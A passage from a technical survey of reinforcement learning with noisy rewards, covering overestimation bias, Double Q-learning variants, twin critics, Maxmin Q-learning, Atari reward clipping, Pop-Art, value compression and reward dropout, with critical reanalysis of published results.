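The bias arises because Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it. An action that wins because of a lucky error keeps that error in its value. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update A, the agent picks the best next action according to A but takes its value from B:

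target for A = r̃ + γ Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

The two tables learn from different rewards, so an action overestimated in A is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in B. In the four-action example, this removes the bias. But if some actions are truly better than others, table A will sometimes choose a worse one, which makes the average target too low.

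Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, where all the difficulty comes from random rewards. The agent could make any of 170 different one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67. The step size was 1/n for the n-th update, which eventually averages out the noise, but early overestimates faded extremely slowly. A step size that shrank more slowly gave estimates of about $9.60. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

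In a second test, the agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal with a reward of 5. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, so the average was −1 and the standard deviation was 11. Over 10,000 runs, Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning. After 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36, but an agent can make better decisions with inaccurate estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly.

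### Noise stored in a replay buffer

The variance formula assumes that every update draws new noise. An agent with a replay buffer stores each observed reward once and trains on it repeatedly, so these repeated updates do not average out the noise in that reward.

Suppose the buffer holds m rewards for the same state and action, and the agent samples them at random until its estimate settles. The average of the stored errors has a variance of σ²/m, which no amount of further training on them removes. Random sampling from the buffer adds some fluctuation, giving:

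variance = σ² [1/m + (1 − 1/m) · α / (2 − α)]

| Stored rewards per action | Variance at α = 0.1, σ = 1 | Bias with four equal actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Fresh draw every time | 0.05 | 0.24 |

With a single stored reward, the bias is more than four times as large as with fresh draws. Atari agents often have only one stored reward for a given screen, because screens rarely repeat exactly. Averaging over similar screens reduces the bias, but a network that fits each stored target too closely loses this benefit.

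The standard DQN settings reuse each reward a moderate number of times. The agent stores the last million steps and trains on a batch of 32 after every four new ones, so each step enters about eight updates before newer data replaces it. With more updates per new step, the agent would learn more from true rewards but would also train on each false one more often.

Experimenters can easily remove this difficulty by accident if they store clean rewards in the buffer and add new noise each time the agent samples them. Each stored step then yields many independent draws, and the noise averages out. An agent in the real world gets only one reading of each reward. Studies of reward noise should therefore report whether they add the noise before or after storage.

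DQN's frozen target network only delays the noise, because errors in the current network reach the targets when its weights are next copied, which happens every 10,000 steps in the standard settings. *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation* notes that replay and target networks improve stability but do not remove the overestimation.

### Double DQN and Averaged-DQN

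Two tables with separate data are easy to keep in a small task, but a second deep network needs extra memory and computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) instead use the target network that DQN already has. Their Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" reports that ordinary DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games tested, even though the games were deterministic and had no added noise. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates grew far too large. Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. But the score in Centipede fell by half, and DQN already played Pong almost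 perfectly despite slightly overestimating its values.

These gains show that ordinary learning errors are enough to cause harmful overestimation, but they do not show how well Double DQN tolerates noisy rewards. Its two networks are less independent than van Hasselt's two tables. The target network is an earlier copy of the current one and has learned from mostly the same stored rewards, so a lucky reward can raise an action's estimate in both. The networks are identical immediately after each copy, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that Double DQN then reverts to Q-learning. To reduce this problem, they copied the current network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000 in a tuned version.

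Averaging is another way to shrink the errors before the agent takes the maximum. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, compute each target from the average of the last K networks. They analyse a chain of states in which each value estimate adds its own independent error with variance σ_m² at the m-th state. The errors accumulate at the start of the chain:

variance at the first state = σ₀² + γ² σ₁² + γ⁴ σ₂² + …

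Averaging K networks reduces this variance by a factor of at least K. On Atari, averaging raised scores and usually made them more consistent. The table gives averages over seven runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Averaged-DQN, K = 5 | Averaged-DQN, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) |
| Seaquest | 68 | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) |
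| Asterix | 210 | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) |

The K-fold reduction assumes that each network makes new errors, which is not true of errors caused by stored reward noise. According to Anschel and colleagues, only 1% of the replay buffer changes between one target network and the next. Ten successive networks therefore learn from mostly the same false rewards, and averaging them cannot remove the errors they share. Averaging should reduce errors from incomplete training more than errors from noisy rewards.

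### The twin critics of TD3 and SAC

Agents with continuous actions cannot compare every possible action, so they train a policy to choose actions with high estimated values. This training favors overestimated actions, much as taking a maximum does. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured the overestimation in DDPG, an older algorithm related to SAC. On Hopper and Walker2d, DDPG's value estimates were clearly higher than the returns its policy earned.

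Double DQN's solution hardly helped, because the policy changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain too similar. Their own agent, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), trains two value networks, or critics, and uses the lower estimate:

target = r̃ + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

TD3 also updates its policy less often than its critics, so the value estimates have time to settle. SAC uses the lower of two estimates as well. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the agent could learn to control a 21-joint humanoid with one Q-function, but it learned significantly faster with two.

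Taking the lower estimate can overcorrect. If two critics have independent normal errors, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the policy avoids undervalued actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats the underestimation as a problem and describes WD3, which mixes the minimum of the two critics with their average.

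TD3's two critics share a replay buffer and train on the same target. A false reward of +2 raises that target for both, so the lower of their two estimates can still contain the error. Twin critics protect the agent much less from reward noise they have both learned than from errors on which they disagree, such as those caused by different starting weights. Reducing the shared error takes more data or a reward estimator like the one Romoff and colleagues used.

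### Maxmin Q-learning

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turn the number of estimates into a setting that controls the bias. The agent keeps N estimates of every action's value, takes the lowest one for each action, and then picks the highest of these:

target = r̃ + γ max over a′ of [min over i of Q_i(s′, a′)]

With only one estimate (N = 1), the method is ordinary Q-learning. At each step, the agent picks an estimate at random and trains it on a separate random batch from the buffer, so the estimates' errors are less similar than those of TD3's critics.

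For M equally good actions whose errors spread evenly between −τ and τ, the expected bias is:

bias = γτ (1 − 2t), where t = [M (M − 1) … 1] / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N) … (1 + 1/N)]

At N = 1 the formula reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's result, γτ(M − 1)/(M + 1). As N grows, the bias falls towards −γτ. But more estimates mean less data for each, and Lan and colleagues show that τ grows with √N if N estimates split the same samples evenly. The table uses their formulas to give the bias for four actions, in units of γτ. In the last two columns, τ is fixed at its value for N = 1.

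| N | Bias, equal data per estimate | Bias, data split between estimates | Variance relative to Q-learning, data split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.33 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 1.35 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.47 | 1.28 |
| 8 | −0.56 | −1.58 | 0.95 |

With four actions, using three estimates (N = 3) removes almost all of the bias. But if the estimates split the data, the variance is 35% higher than for Q-learning. It doesn't fall below Q-learning's until N = 8, where the agent greatly underestimates values. By the same formulas, N = 8 would be unbiased only with about 160 actions. A replay buffer reduces this trade-off because several estimates can learn from the same step, although they then share its noise.

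The main test with noisy rewards used Mountain Car. At each step, the agent observed a reward drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² and a mean of −1, the true reward. Lan and colleagues trained each method for 1,000 episodes, averaged the results over 100 runs, and chose the best of five step sizes for each method and noise level. The agents used tile coding, which divides the states into overlapping cells, instead of a neural network.

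All the methods performed similarly at low noise. As the variance increased, Q-learning, Double Q-learning and an averaged version of Q-learning became much less stable than Maxmin Q-learning. At the highest level, Q-learning and the averaged version failed to reach the top within 5,000 steps, and Double Q-learning still had runs of more than 400 steps after many episodes. This level is σ = 50 in the main text but σ² = 50, or σ of about 7, in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the other noise levels in the experiment are also variances. If so, the noise was about seven times the size of the true reward, which is below the strongest level in bsuite's version of the task.

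A rough calculation suggests why Q-learning broke down. Mountain Car has three actions, and Lan and colleagues do not discount its rewards. At the largest step size they tried, 0.08, three equally good actions would give an upward bias of about 0.17σ per step. At σ² = 10 the bias is 0.5, too small to offset the true reward of −1 per step. At σ² = 50 it is 1.2, so continuing would appear better than finishing the episode. A smaller step size reduces the bias, but the agent learns less in 1,000 episodes. These numbers are approximate because tile coding shares errors between neighbouring states.

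Overestimation can also help. In another experiment, the agent chose between ending the episode with a reward of 0 and moving to a state with eight actions, each with a random reward between μ − 1 and μ + 1. When μ was 0.1, the noisy state was the better choice. Q-learning learned to choose it fastest because it overestimated that state's value, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When μ was −0.1, every method learned to avoid the noisy state, but Double Q-learning did so first and Q-learning last. These results are averages of 5,000 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

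An agent that undervalues an uncertain but good action may stop trying it and never collect the rewards that would correct its estimate. This weakens Fujimoto and colleagues' case for preferring underestimation to overestimation. Which bias is safer depends on whether the noisy parts of a task are also the valuable ones.

Lan and colleagues also tested a deep version of Maxmin on seven games, with 20 runs each. It did at least as well as the other agents, although it sometimes learned more slowly at first. They added no reward noise to these games, so the evidence that Maxmin tolerates noisy rewards comes from their Mountain Car experiments, which didn't use a deep network.

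*Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) returns to van Hasselt's original idea and studies Deep Double Q-learning, including the effects of its network architecture, replay ratio (the number of updates per new step) and batch sampling method. These choices also determine how much noise the two sets of estimates share, so they should matter even more when rewards are noisy.

### Targets with several rewards

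An agent can also reduce the bias by taking the maximum less often. To do this, it can add up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate, as A2C does. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 that using more observed rewards would reduce overestimation. But when the rewards are noisy, their noise adds up too. For n = 5, the noise in the target has a standard deviation of about 2.2σ instead of σ, so each maximum has about 2.2 times the bias.

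With n = 5, a value estimate passes through only a fifth as many maxima on its way back from a distant state as it does with one-step targets. In the earlier example with four actions, this reduces the total bias from 23 to about 10, and n = 20 reduces it to about 4. The individual estimates are noisier, however, so the agent may need more data to rank its actions correctly. With a replay buffer, the stored rewards also reflect actions chosen by an older policy, which the agent may no longer take.

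### Classification instead of squared error

DQN usually trains its network by minimising the squared difference between the estimate and the target, so a target twice as far from the estimate produces a gradient twice as large. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replace the squared error with a classification loss. Their main method, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each bin. It turns each target into a narrow bell curve spread over about six neighbouring bins, and the average of the predicted distribution is the value estimate. A single extreme target has a limited effect on the network because the predicted and target probabilities can differ by at most 1 in any bin.

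Farebrother and colleagues compared HL-Gauss with a squared-error agent on 17 Atari games, using three seeds per game. The agents learned offline from recorded play, with a random number between 0 and η added to each reward. As η rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and 1, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than the squared-error agent. They report these results only as curves.

The noise is always positive, so it also raises the average reward by η/2. With γ = 0.99, this increases the value of a state by up to 50η if the game continues for a long time:

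| η | Average added per step | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest rise in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 50 |

States close to the end of a game gain less value, so the noise gives the agent an incentive to stay alive, as the false rewards from a confusion matrix do. The random part of the noise is fairly small by comparison. Even at η = 1, its standard deviation is slightly below the σ = 0.3 that Romoff and colleagues used on Atari.

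The shift could also affect the two losses differently. HL-Gauss appears to have used the same value range as the other classification methods in the study, from −10 to 10, so it could not represent the full rise in value at η = 0.3 or above. This limit may have reduced the effect of the false reward for survival or hidden real differences between good states. Subtracting η/2 from every reward would leave only the random part of the noise and show whether classification tolerates that noise better.

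The effect of the noise also depends on whether the experimenters added it once to the recorded data or redrew it for every batch, which the paper does not specify. The agents trained for 6.25 million updates on a tenth of DQN's recorded play. If a full recording holds 50 million steps, as in standard DQN training, and each batch holds 32 steps, the agents used each step about 40 times. Noise added once would then severely test whether the network memorises false rewards, while redrawn noise would largely average out.

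Other experiments in the study suggest that classification helps mainly with the changing targets produced by taking the maximum over next actions. When Farebrother and colleagues trained the agents offline with SARSA, which uses the recorded next action instead of the one with the highest estimated value, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. SARSA and ordinary Q-learning used the same recorded rewards, so randomness in those rewards alone cannot explain the advantage under Q-learning.

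## Reward clipping on Atari as deliberate distortion

Atari agents usually learn from clipped rewards even when nobody adds noise. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues kept only the sign of each reward to limit the errors in the value estimates, because large errors produce large changes to the network. With all rewards the same size, one learning rate could work for every game. They warned that clipping might make the agent play worse.

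*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives maximum Atari scores that range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016). *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) explains that this was done for stability, because DQN's training can diverge when its targets vary too much.

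### Cutting to a range or taking the sign

Clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 leaves a reward of 0.3 unchanged, while taking the sign turns it into 1. The two rules give identical results on ordinary Atari games because scores are whole numbers, so every non-zero reward is at least 1 in size. The choice matters once noise turns rewards into fractions.

The 2015 DQN also limited the temporal-difference error, the gap between a target and the current estimate, to the same range. This second limit can cause serious errors if the rewards are not clipped too. Suppose an action earns 100 points one time in ten, otherwise nothing, and no rewards follow. Its true value is 10. With errors limited to 1, the estimate q settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

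0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × q, so q ≈ 0.11

If the reward is clipped to 1 first, the action is worth 0.1 on average, and the estimate settles at exactly that value. When van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN-style agents without reward clipping, they also removed the limit on errors.

### A fixed error that makes training easier

In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that eats four ghosts in a row gets 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, for a total of 3,000, while four pellets at 10 points each give 40. After clipping, both totals are 4, so the agent has no reason to chase ghosts when pellets are easier to reach. Van Hasselt and colleagues put a pellet at 25 points instead of 10, but the clipped total is the same. Pohlen and colleagues give the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping makes knocking down one pin worth as much as knocking down all ten.

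Clipping always turns rewards of 10 and 200 points into 1, so more data cannot restore the difference between them. Wang and colleagues correct flipped rewards with surrogate rewards, which they compute by inverting a confusion matrix. No surrogate reward can recover the difference here, because clipping makes the matrix's rows for 10 and 200 points identical, and a matrix with two identical rows has no inverse.

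The effect of reward clipping depends on the game. Pong's rewards are already −1, 0 and 1, so clipping changes nothing. If all the rewards in a game have the same size and sign, clipping only rescales them. Clipping can change the best policy only when an agent has to weigh rewards of different sizes against each other.

Clipping helps by making the network's updates more similar in size across games. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to a deep network's lower layers, because both the errors and the weights above those layers grow with the targets. They measured the gradients, which set the size of the updates, while Double DQN learned 57 games. With raw rewards, the typical gradient sizes in the middle 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four. Much of the remaining spread probably comes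 from how often each game gives a reward, which clipping doesn't change.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. It keeps the true rewards and rescales the training targets instead. The agent tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation s of its targets Y, and trains the network on:

normalised target = (Y − μ) / s

To get a value estimate in points, the agent multiplies the network's output by s and adds μ. Without a correction, changing μ or s would therefore shift every estimate. Suppose the network outputs 2 while μ = 10 and s = 5, so the estimate is 20 points. If μ then rises to 20 and s to 10, the same output would give 40. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights and offset of the last layer so that the output becomes 0 and the estimate stays at 20.

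The method also limits how far one extreme target can move the network. If each new target has a weight of β in the running averages, the normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, however large the reward. Pop-Art narrowed the range of typical gradient sizes to between roughly 1 and 20, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then compared Double DQN with clipping to Double DQN with Pop-Art on 57 games, after 200 million frames of training. The last column gives the Pop-Art agent's improvement over random play as a percentage of the clipped agent's improvement.

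| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art | Pop-Art relative to clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 | 1,416% |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 | 384% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 1,683 | 3,470 | 210% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 | 194% |
| Bowling | 23 | 68 | 102 | 176% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 99% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 419 | 344 | 82% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 16,453 | 10,932 | 66% |
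| Q\*bert | 164 | 15,089 | 5,237 | 34% |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 | 27% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 | 14% |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 | 0% |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, as expected, because its unclipped rewards reflect how many points they are worth. Less predictably, it scored lower than the clipped agent in Time Pilot. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this result to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead. A more accurate reward can therefore lead to a worse score if the agent has another weakness that the clipped reward hides.

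Across the 57 games, neither method was clearly better. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32, and the median difference was +0.4 percentage points on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The paper also reports a mean difference of +34 percentage points, but this figure is unreliable. Applying the same scale to the raw scores in the appendix gives a mean of about −260, almost entirely because of Video Pinball, where the human player beats random play by only 1,411 points in raw score. Without that game, the mean is about +57.

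The individual scores also need some caution, because the clipped scores come from an earlier paper and the results table gives one score per game with no measure of variation between seeds. The large differences in Centipede and Star Gunner are unlikely to be pure chance, but the one in Breakout could be.

### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues also keep the true rewards, but make large values smaller with a function h:

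h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01 z

The network learns compressed values. To form a target, the agent converts the next state's value back to points, adds the reward and compresses the sum:

target = h(r + γ h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

A related function, symlog(z) = sign(z) ln(|z| + 1), grows even more slowly. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, uses it to compress numbers that its networks predict. The table shows how each function changes individual rewards.

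| Points | Clipped | h | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55.0 | 7.4 |

The largest ghost reward is 160 times the reward for a pellet in raw points, about 23 times after applying h, and about 3 times after applying symlog, but both functions preserve the order of rewards. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task, learning with h leads to the same best policy as learning with the true values.

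The proof does not cover random rewards, for which compression can change the best policy. If an action gives 0 or 200 points with equal probability, the compressed values are 0 and 15.2. Their average is 7.6, which converts back to only 62 points, although the true average is 100. An agent that learns this compressed average would prefer a guaranteed 70 points, because compression shrinks large rewards more than small ones. Zero-mean reward noise similarly makes the agent underestimate positive values and overestimate negative ones, although the bias is small when the noise is small compared with the value.

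Pohlen and colleagues tested their compression operator inside Ape-X DQfD, a large DQN-style agent that also learns from human demonstrations. On six games, training stayed stable without it, but scores were significantly worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also lowered scores. They suspect this is because the demonstrations contain large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's running averages have adjusted.

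On Bowling, Ape-X DQfD scored 216 with unclipped rewards, while two agents trained on clipped rewards, Rainbow and Ape-X DQN, scored 30 and 18, below the random-play score of 35. This gap is not clear evidence against clipping, because Ape-X DQfD also had demonstrations and a discount factor of 0.999, and either could explain much of the difference. Across all 42 games in the study, Ape-X DQfD's median score with the standard network was 339% of human level, compared with 421% for Ape-X DQN, which collected data from almost three times as many parallel copies of the game.

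By 2021, compression had nonetheless become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied it to A3C, and *Agent57* (2020) used it in a later DQN-style agent.

### Why clipping is hard to beat

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of handling reward size by training A2C on 57 Atari games, with eight seeds per game and everything else unchanged. Raw rewards did very badly, even though the optimiser adapts its step sizes and the agent limits the size of its gradients. Pop-Art, which corrects for scale without losing information, did much better, and clipping did better still. This suggests that clipping does more than solve the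 problem of scale, since otherwise Pop-Art should have beaten it. Pop-Art did beat clipping in a few games, such as Centipede, where clipped agents got stuck with poor strategies.

Pop-Art solves the scale problem, at least in a small test. Hessel and colleagues multiplied all rewards on a nine-state chain by a constant, much as bsuite's reward-scale experiment does. A2C's performance fell quickly as the constant moved away from 1, but with Pop-Art it held up over several orders of magnitude.

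Clipping must therefore help in some other way. Hessel and colleagues suggest that counting rewards is a good strategy in many Atari games, because a player who scores often usually survives and eventually reaches the larger rewards. Clipping also makes small, common rewards count for more relative to rare, large ones, which gives the agent more frequent feedback. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) also suggests that the design of Atari games favors counting rewards. Its method divides the agent's errors by a scale based on past returns, but reward clipping gave a significantly higher mean score.

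*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) allows a rough estimate of how much of clipping's benefit comes from scale. In that study, one network learned all 57 games at once using IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm. The table gives the median score as a percentage of human level.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | close to 0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

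Clipping raised performance by about 60 percentage points without Pop-Art but only 9 with it, and the 9 may be within the normal variation between runs. Most of clipping's benefit here came from making the games' rewards similar in size. This matters especially when a single network learns all the games, because a game with huge rewards can otherwise dominate the updates.

The effect of clipping may also depend on the algorithm. *DNA* (2022), a study of PPO and a variant with two separate networks, found that clipping had no advantage over reward normalisation and speculates that deep Q-learning may need clipping more. The finding rests on only five games, and Hessel and colleagues' A2C is closer to PPO than to Q-learning, so the evidence is mixed.

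Clipping is also specific to Atari. Hessel and colleagues moved two A2C agents, without retuning them, to 28 robot-control tasks whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. The agent with Pop-Art and other adaptive parts clearly beat the one with the usual Atari settings. The weaker agent must have done worse because of its other settings, such as its fixed discount factor and repeated actions, or because it had no normalisation.

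### Adding noise before or after clipping

When experimenters add noise to rewards and also clip them, the order of the two operations affects how much damage the noise does. If they add the noise after clipping, the reward error on a step without points has standard deviation σ, and the reward on a scoring step averages 1.

If noise is added before the agent reduces each reward to its sign, the zero reward on every step without points becomes +1 or −1 with equal probability, however small σ is. Even σ = 0.001 would therefore do more harm than σ = 0.4 added after clipping, the strongest level at which Romoff and colleagues tested A2C.

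Cutting to a range is much gentler. A zero with noise of 0.1 stays close to 0.1 in size. A one-point reward, however, sits exactly at the upper limit, so positive errors disappear and negative ones remain. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, and the average of the surviving errors is:

average observed reward ≈ 1 − σ/√(2π) ≈ 1 − 0.4σ

This approximation holds while σ is well below 1. At larger values, the lower limit of −1 also cuts off some negative errors. The table compares the three orders for a game with one-point rewards.

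| Order | Noise on a zero reward, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 1 | Average of a one-point reward, σ = 0.4 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then add noise | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add noise, then cut to range | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Add noise, then take the sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

In games with larger rewards, clipping after the noise is added removes the noise from scoring steps. A 25-point reward in Q\*bert with an error of 0.4 is still far above the limit of 1, so the agent always observes 1. Noise still alters the reward on steps without points, and this causes most of the harm in games where points are rare.

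Clipping rewards before adding noise makes the same σ comparable across games, but it removes the extra robustness that large rewards would have had. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man's raw scores have noise with σ = 4, which is 0.4 times the value of a pellet. A 200-point ghost is then worth 50 times σ. If the experimenter clips first and adds noise with σ = 0.4, the ghost is worth only 2.5 times σ, just like a pellet.

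The steady decline in A2C's scores as σ rose also suggests that Romoff and colleagues clipped rewards before adding noise. If they had added the noise first, A2C would have done about equally badly at every noise level. Farebrother and colleagues used noise that is always positive. If they had taken the sign of the reward after adding it, every zero would have become exactly 1 and performance would have been the same at every noise level, but it fell as the noise increased. Their curves don't show whether they added the noise after clipping or before truncating rewards to a range.

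Wang and colleagues' confusion matrices for Atari covered only the rewards 0 and 1, which suggests that they clipped rewards before adding the flips. Clipping again afterwards would not affect uncorrected agents, because a flipped 0 or 1 is still 0 or 1, but it would affect corrected ones. At flip rates of 0.3, the surrogate rewards are 1.75 and −0.75. Clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 changes the 1.75 to 1, and the averages become 0.475 for a true reward of 1 and −0.225 for a true reward of 0. The agent would then lose reward, on average, on every step without points and have a reason to end the game early. An experimenter therefore has to turn off any clipping that comes after the correction.

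Clipping rewards after noise is added can be useful when the noise has extreme values. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) adds noise with infinite variance to the rewards in Mountain Car, where the true reward is −1 per step. With this noise, halving the typical error of an average takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times for Gaussian noise. Clipping makes the variance finite. It also pulls the average reward towards zero, but by the same amount at every step, so reaching the top of the hill quickly remains the best policy.

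The experiment compared three versions of DQN over 24 seeds: one without clipping, one with a fixed range and one that adapted its limit during training. The best fixed range was −5 to 5, and the adaptive version beat both others. The researchers tuned the limits for both clipping methods but left the other settings at their defaults, so the comparison does not show how well DQN could do without clipping if it had, for example, a smaller learning rate.

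## Rewards observed only some of the time or at a cost

An agent may not receive the reward for an action because a sensor failed or its human trainer was away. How much this harms learning depends on what the software reports instead. It may report a zero, which the agent can't tell from a true reward of zero, or mark the reward as missing, so that the agent can skip it or try to predict it. In some tasks the agent must accept a penalty to see the reward, for example for calling a human over, and has to decide when seeing it is worth the penalty.

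### Missing rewards shown as zero

Reward dropout replaces each reward with zero with probability ε. A true reward r then has these properties:

mean = (1 − ε) r

variance = (1 − ε) r² − (1 − ε)² r² = ε (1 − ε) r²

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative size of the noise:

noise-to-mean ratio = √(ε (1 − ε)) / (1 − ε) = √(ε / (1 − ε))

For a single reward, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 1 at 50% dropout, 1.7 at 75%, 3 at 90% and 4.4 at 95%. An agent with frequent rewards can average over many of them. If a robot earns the same reward at every step and γ is 0.99, the standard deviation of its discounted return at 90% dropout is only about 21% of the mean. An agent whose return depends on a single point can't average this way, and at 90% dropout it sees that point one time in ten.

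Romoff and colleagues tested dropout with the same agents, seeds and training lengths as in their Gaussian experiments. The table gives scores for plain PPO and for PPO with their reward estimator, the network that learns to predict rewards.

| Task | Agent | ε = 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,392 | 1,613 | 1,232 | 1,293 | 1,239 | 98 |
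| HalfCheetah | With estimator | 1,245 | 1,379 | 1,077 | 1,283 | 1,148 | 593 |
| Hopper | PPO | 1,855 | 1,675 | 1,884 | 1,721 | 1,024 | 1,032 |
| Hopper | With estimator | 1,832 | 1,946 | 1,790 | 1,756 | 1,754 | 1,863 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 2,341 | 1,692 | 1,358 | 1,655 | 680 | 601 |
| Walker2d | With estimator | 2,456 | 2,258 | 2,291 | 2,187 | 2,228 | 1,384 |
| Reacher | PPO | −6.5 | −8.4 | −8.5 | −10.8 | −15.6 | −53.3 |
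| Reacher | With estimator | −7.1 | −11.8 | −14.2 | −16.7 | −25.2 | −44.3 |

PPO on HalfCheetah kept 91% of its improvement over random actions when 90% of rewards were removed, but only 22% when 95% were removed. PPO agents that also predicted rewards as an extra task fell just as sharply, from 811 to 114, so the drop is probably real. Its cause is less clear, since the noise-to-mean ratio rises only from 3 to 4.4. Reacher agents also collapsed at 95%, doing worse than random actions, while Hopper agents did no worse than at 90%.

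The Atari scores are again averages over all of training.

| Game | Agent | ε = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A2C | 2,152 | 1,555 | 919 | 492 |
| Beam Rider | With estimator | 2,640 | 2,390 | 1,751 | 627 |
| Breakout | A2C | 252 | 256 | 223 | 102 |
| Breakout | With estimator | 271 | 268 | 245 | 174 |
| Pong | A2C | 10.0 | −0.5 | −6.7 | −20.3 |
| Pong | With estimator | 9.9 | 4.6 | −2.3 | −19.7 |
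| Q\*bert | A2C | 4,540 | 2,535 | 1,666 | 564 |
| Q\*bert | With estimator | 4,639 | 4,303 | 3,504 | 1,649 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 1,381 | 1,196 | 938 | 400 |
| Seaquest | With estimator | 993 | 746 | 690 | 452 |
| Space Invaders | A2C | 630 | 563 | 496 | 348 |
| Space Invaders | With estimator | 580 | 590 | 496 | 461 |

On average, plain A2C retained 77% of its improvement over random play at 30% dropout, 56% at 50% and 21% at 75%. In Pong, it was close to random play at 75%. Individual scores are uncertain. At 50% dropout in Pong, A2C with the extra prediction task scored −20.3, compared with −6.7 for plain A2C. With three seeds, a few runs that never started learning could cause such a gap. Plain A2C's Beam Rider score at 30% dropout, 1,555.07, is almost identical to the 1,555.06 listed for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, so one of the two may be a copying error.

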